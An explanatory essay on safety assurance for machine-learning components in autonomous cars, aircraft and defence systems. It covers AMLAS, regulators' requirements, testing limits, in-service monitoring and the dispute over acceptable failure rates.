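The best-known method for building such a case around a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages, using a network that detects stop signs as an example. AMLAS is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before they go into service, so it would suit the car's vision component but not a planner trained by reinforcement learning.

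Each stage comes with a template for part of the argument. The team fills in the blanks with its own claims, evidence and assumptions.

In the first stage, scoping, analysts start from the hazards of the whole car and work out what the component must do, without yet mentioning machine learning. They decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, then allow for how many signs the car will meet and how many camera frames will show each one. In the example, this produces three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres, it must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

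These are much easier to test than "recognise stop signs", but the first has a gap. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that misses one sign in 20 in every frame can still find signs in 95% of frames. The false-alarm limit also depends on the rest of the car, since at ten frames a second it allows a false sign every ten seconds on average.

In the second stage, the team translates the requirements into quantities that developers can measure on a network. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its reports are right and how closely it outlines each sign. They require a score of at least 0.90, and the team has to justify the claim that a network with that score meets the three original requirements.

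The score must also hold across a range of conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, so testing 100 signs in each would take 172,800.

AMLAS offers two ways to check the translation. Experts can review it, or the team can simulate a car whose detector exactly meets the requirements and see whether the car stays safe. The simulation could expose the gap in the 95% requirement if the team includes a detector that never detects one sign in 20.

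The third stage deals with the data, which AMLAS treats as an encoding of the specification. Where engineers used to write down the component's behaviour, they now write requirements for its data, under four headings:

- **Relevance:** the pictures must resemble what this car's cameras will record where it will drive.
- **Completeness:** they must cover the listed conditions.
- **Accuracy:** labelling and processing errors must stay within stated limits.
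- **Balance:** there must be enough examples of each kind of object, including rare but dangerous ones.

The team justifies these requirements in a report, logs how it produced the data, and keeps separate datasets for development, internal testing and final verification. A reviewer can therefore check whether the data include enough images of school buses in the rain, even though nobody can specify what a school bus looks like in pixels.

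In the fourth stage, the team trains the network. In the fifth, testers verify it on inputs not used in training, and in the sixth, the team checks that it still meets the car's safety requirements once installed. At any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. For instance, if verification shows that the network misses signs in fog, the team may have to revise the list of conditions and collect more pictures.

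The argument assumes that the earlier hazard analysis found the right requirements. If that analysis omitted stopped school buses, a team could follow all six stages correctly and still produce a car that drives past one.

### Can a documented process bound a failure rate?

A team could also complete every stage and still not know how often the car will pass a bus. A mean average precision of 0.90 doesn't measure how often the car fails, and a complete set of documents can make it easy to overlook that the failure rate is missing.

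Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, stress that a safety case should show that a system meets a limit derived from the risk society will tolerate, rather than set the limit itself. Their example is the safety integrity levels used in industry, which allow a safety function to fail on up to one demand in 10 at the lowest level and one in 10,000 at the highest. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating those limits takes about 30 and 30,000 failure-free tests. This much testing is feasible if the tests match real use, so developers who claim no more than these levels have little excuse for omitting the limit from their safety case.

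Supporters of AMLAS can reply that its first stage starts from a number, the acceptable misses per 1,000 miles, and that the later stages produce evidence about it. They can also point out that conservative Bayesian inference needs prior confidence as well as tests, and that a documented process is a natural source of that confidence.

This reply is only partly convincing. Engineers trust the conventional process because aircraft software developed under it has a long service record, and AMLAS is too new to have one. Following AMLAS can show that a team avoided known mistakes, such as training on pictures from the wrong country, but nobody knows yet how much less often the networks fail as a result. For now, the failure rate in the assurance case has to come from tests of the whole car.

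### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much they do without people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

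In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for AI. They cover Levels 1 and 2, and EASA deferred reinforcement learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. A separate draft of exploratory guidance from June 2026 covers reinforcement learning and Level 3, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. That draft therefore covers a flight controller that is trained by reinforcement learning and flies without a pilot, but the first proposed specifications do not.

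EASA's guidance adds phases for training and checking the model to the V-shaped development process, making it W-shaped. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists what applicants must provide, including numerical limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data and evidence that it is stable throughout its operational design domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the agency wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. The paper suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each.

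Like filling the whole input space with tests, this is manageable for five inputs but not for twenty. Developers must also show that the data occur in the right proportions, and *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds that no comprehensive process yet satisfies both demands. EASA has kept its standard of evidence high, but for now developers can probably meet it only for networks with few inputs.

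An industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, is meant to give developers a detailed process. A joint committee has worked on it since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan, not a set of approval requirements. It favours starting with low-risk uses, and it separates systems that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service.

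### Road vehicles

The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in automated valet parking. A footnote suggests that manufacturers could aim for 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, compared with one per 92 million miles on American roads. To demonstrate that rate by the 3/p rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, of driving without a death. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were covering in October 2025, testing one software release would take more than seven years. Manufacturers may use other measures, as long as they show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with a manually driven one in similar service.

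The regulation also lists scenarios. At up to 60 kilometres an hour, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, it need only reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 kilometres an hour. A car could therefore meet this requirement and still hit a child who steps out from behind a school bus. Manufacturers must add scenarios for other reasonably foreseeable dangers, and authorities audit how the manufacturers chose them.

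So far the EU has also limited vehicle numbers. According to draft text published by Europalov, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 of each type a year, and the Commission planned to lift this limit first for valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 rules in March.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two sets of global rules for automated driving. They cover cars that drive themselves but may ask a driver to take over, and cars that need no driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But a United Nations treaty notice (2026) gives governments six months to object to one of them, a draft regulation submitted on 28 July,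 so that one can't take effect before late January 2027.

Meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UNECE's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard and presumes no approach better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore define that driver differently, and the authority would have to judge both definitions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

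Three voluntary standards help manufacturers build their cases. ISO 21448, also called SOTIF, deals with dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera blinded by the sun. Under it, developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a target they have justified. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI, including a safety analysis of the datasets. The consultancy exida (2025) warns that it can be unclear how to meet these requirements, and BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through the example of an object detector. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It specifies what a safety case must contain but sets no pass mark. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026)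 explains that an argument is valid under UL 4600 if evidence supports every claim and objective data support the evidence.

### General industry and defence

For machinery and other industrial equipment, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which nobody can identify adequate methods. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements.

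The Department of Defense issued two guidebooks in 2025, one on AI-enabled systems and one on autonomous systems. The second, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, is not a directive. It warns that learned components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios" and recommends repeated testing, runtime guards, hazard analysis and assurance cases. It also suggests certifying systems task by task, which would limit each approval to what the tests covered.

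| Rules or guidance | How much testing is enough | Identified hazards | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | No number of tests, but evidence for the whole operational design domain | Evidence must link to the aircraft's safety assessment | First proposal leaves out Level 3 and reinforcement learning |
| FAA roadmap | Not yet defined | Existing aviation safety process | Low-risk uses first |
| EU regulation | Listed scenarios and an optional target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Scenarios for foreseeable dangers, with an audit | Set areas, set routes and valet parking |
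| UN rules | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Safety management system and safety case | Excludes driver assistance |
| ISO 21448 | The developer sets and justifies a target | Reduce known hazards, search for unknown ones | Excludes faults in hardware and software |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The developer argues that data and tests are enough | AI safety requirements and dataset analysis | Road vehicles |
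| UL 4600 | No pass mark, but evidence for every claim | The safety case must address them | Excludes vehicles that need a supervising driver |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No requirement | Measures depend on the AI and its use | Guidance only |
| US defence guidebook | No number, but repeated testing | Hazard analysis and runtime guards | Military systems that act physically |

None of them specifies how many tests are enough for a system with learned components. The only failure rate in the table is the optional EU target, which no manufacturer could demonstrate by driving before release.

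### What monitoring in service can show

Regulators increasingly fill this gap with evidence collected after release. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor and report how their cars perform, and the cars must record safety-relevant data. Developers can then update the assurance case as results come in, for example by using subjective logic, which divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In its usual form, 95 successes and 3 failures give 95% belief, 3% disbelief and 2% uncertainty, and the uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate.

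Monitoring works well for failures that are fairly common. Suppose a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week and normally passes two of them illegally, until an update doubles that rate. If the company investigates whenever it counts 14 or more violations in four weeks, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of four-week periods at the normal rate, and a 73% chance of noticing the doubling in the four weeks after the update. By the end of those four weeks, however, the fleet will have illegally passed 16 buses on average.

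Monitoring deaths can expose a bad system much sooner than it can confirm a good one. If 1,500 cars each drive ten hours a day, they cover about 5.5 million hours in a year. At the EU's suggested rate, they would cause about one death every two years, so a year without a death does little to confirm that they meet that rate. If the true rate were ten times as high, they would cause an average of 5.5 deaths a year, and the chance of a year without any would be only 0.4%. Capping the number of cars therefore limits the harm while the evidence comes in, but this method detects a problem only after people have died.

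### The dispute over thresholds

Some officials want to rely on monitoring so that they can field systems sooner. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of them from the Pentagon's AI office, argue that the US military must adopt AI faster than it has adopted earlier technology. They would save time by telling developers clearly what evidence to produce and by reusing documents from existing safety and security reviews. Approval would depend on continued oversight, with new checks at intervals or after certain events. They do not propose accepting more risk, but their definition of an "assured" system includes no failure rate. It requires that the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the system's main claim and have accepted the case for it.

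Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI developers and their supporters of using an arms race with China to justify weaker safety limits. They mainly criticize the military use of foundation models, but their argument applies more widely. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate risks and leave society's decision-makers to judge which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both, often promising to avoid "catastrophe" without giving a number.

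They also reject average human performance as a yardstick, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks that people accept. About 120 people per million die on American roads each year, so cars that only matched the average driver would exceed even that limit. The "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules is a stricter standard, but nobody has agreed on how much stricter it is.

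In civil aviation, EASA has refused to lower established safety targets, so many learned controllers have no route to approval. Road safety never had an agreed failure rate for automated cars, so the new rules have not lowered one, but they give manufacturers a lot of freedom to choose their own. In defence, each programme decides what risk is acceptable, and much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders can hardly tell whether targets have been lowered.

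The case for faster fielding is strongest where a system already has a better record than the people it replaces. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars crashed about a third as often as human drivers, so keeping them off the road until every doubt was gone would also have done harm. But Waymo's cars also drove past stopped school buses, which put the children getting off at risk despite the low overall crash rate. An authority can account for both by setting a limit for each serious hazard as well as for crashes overall, and by stating in advance how many violations will lead it to take the cars off the road.
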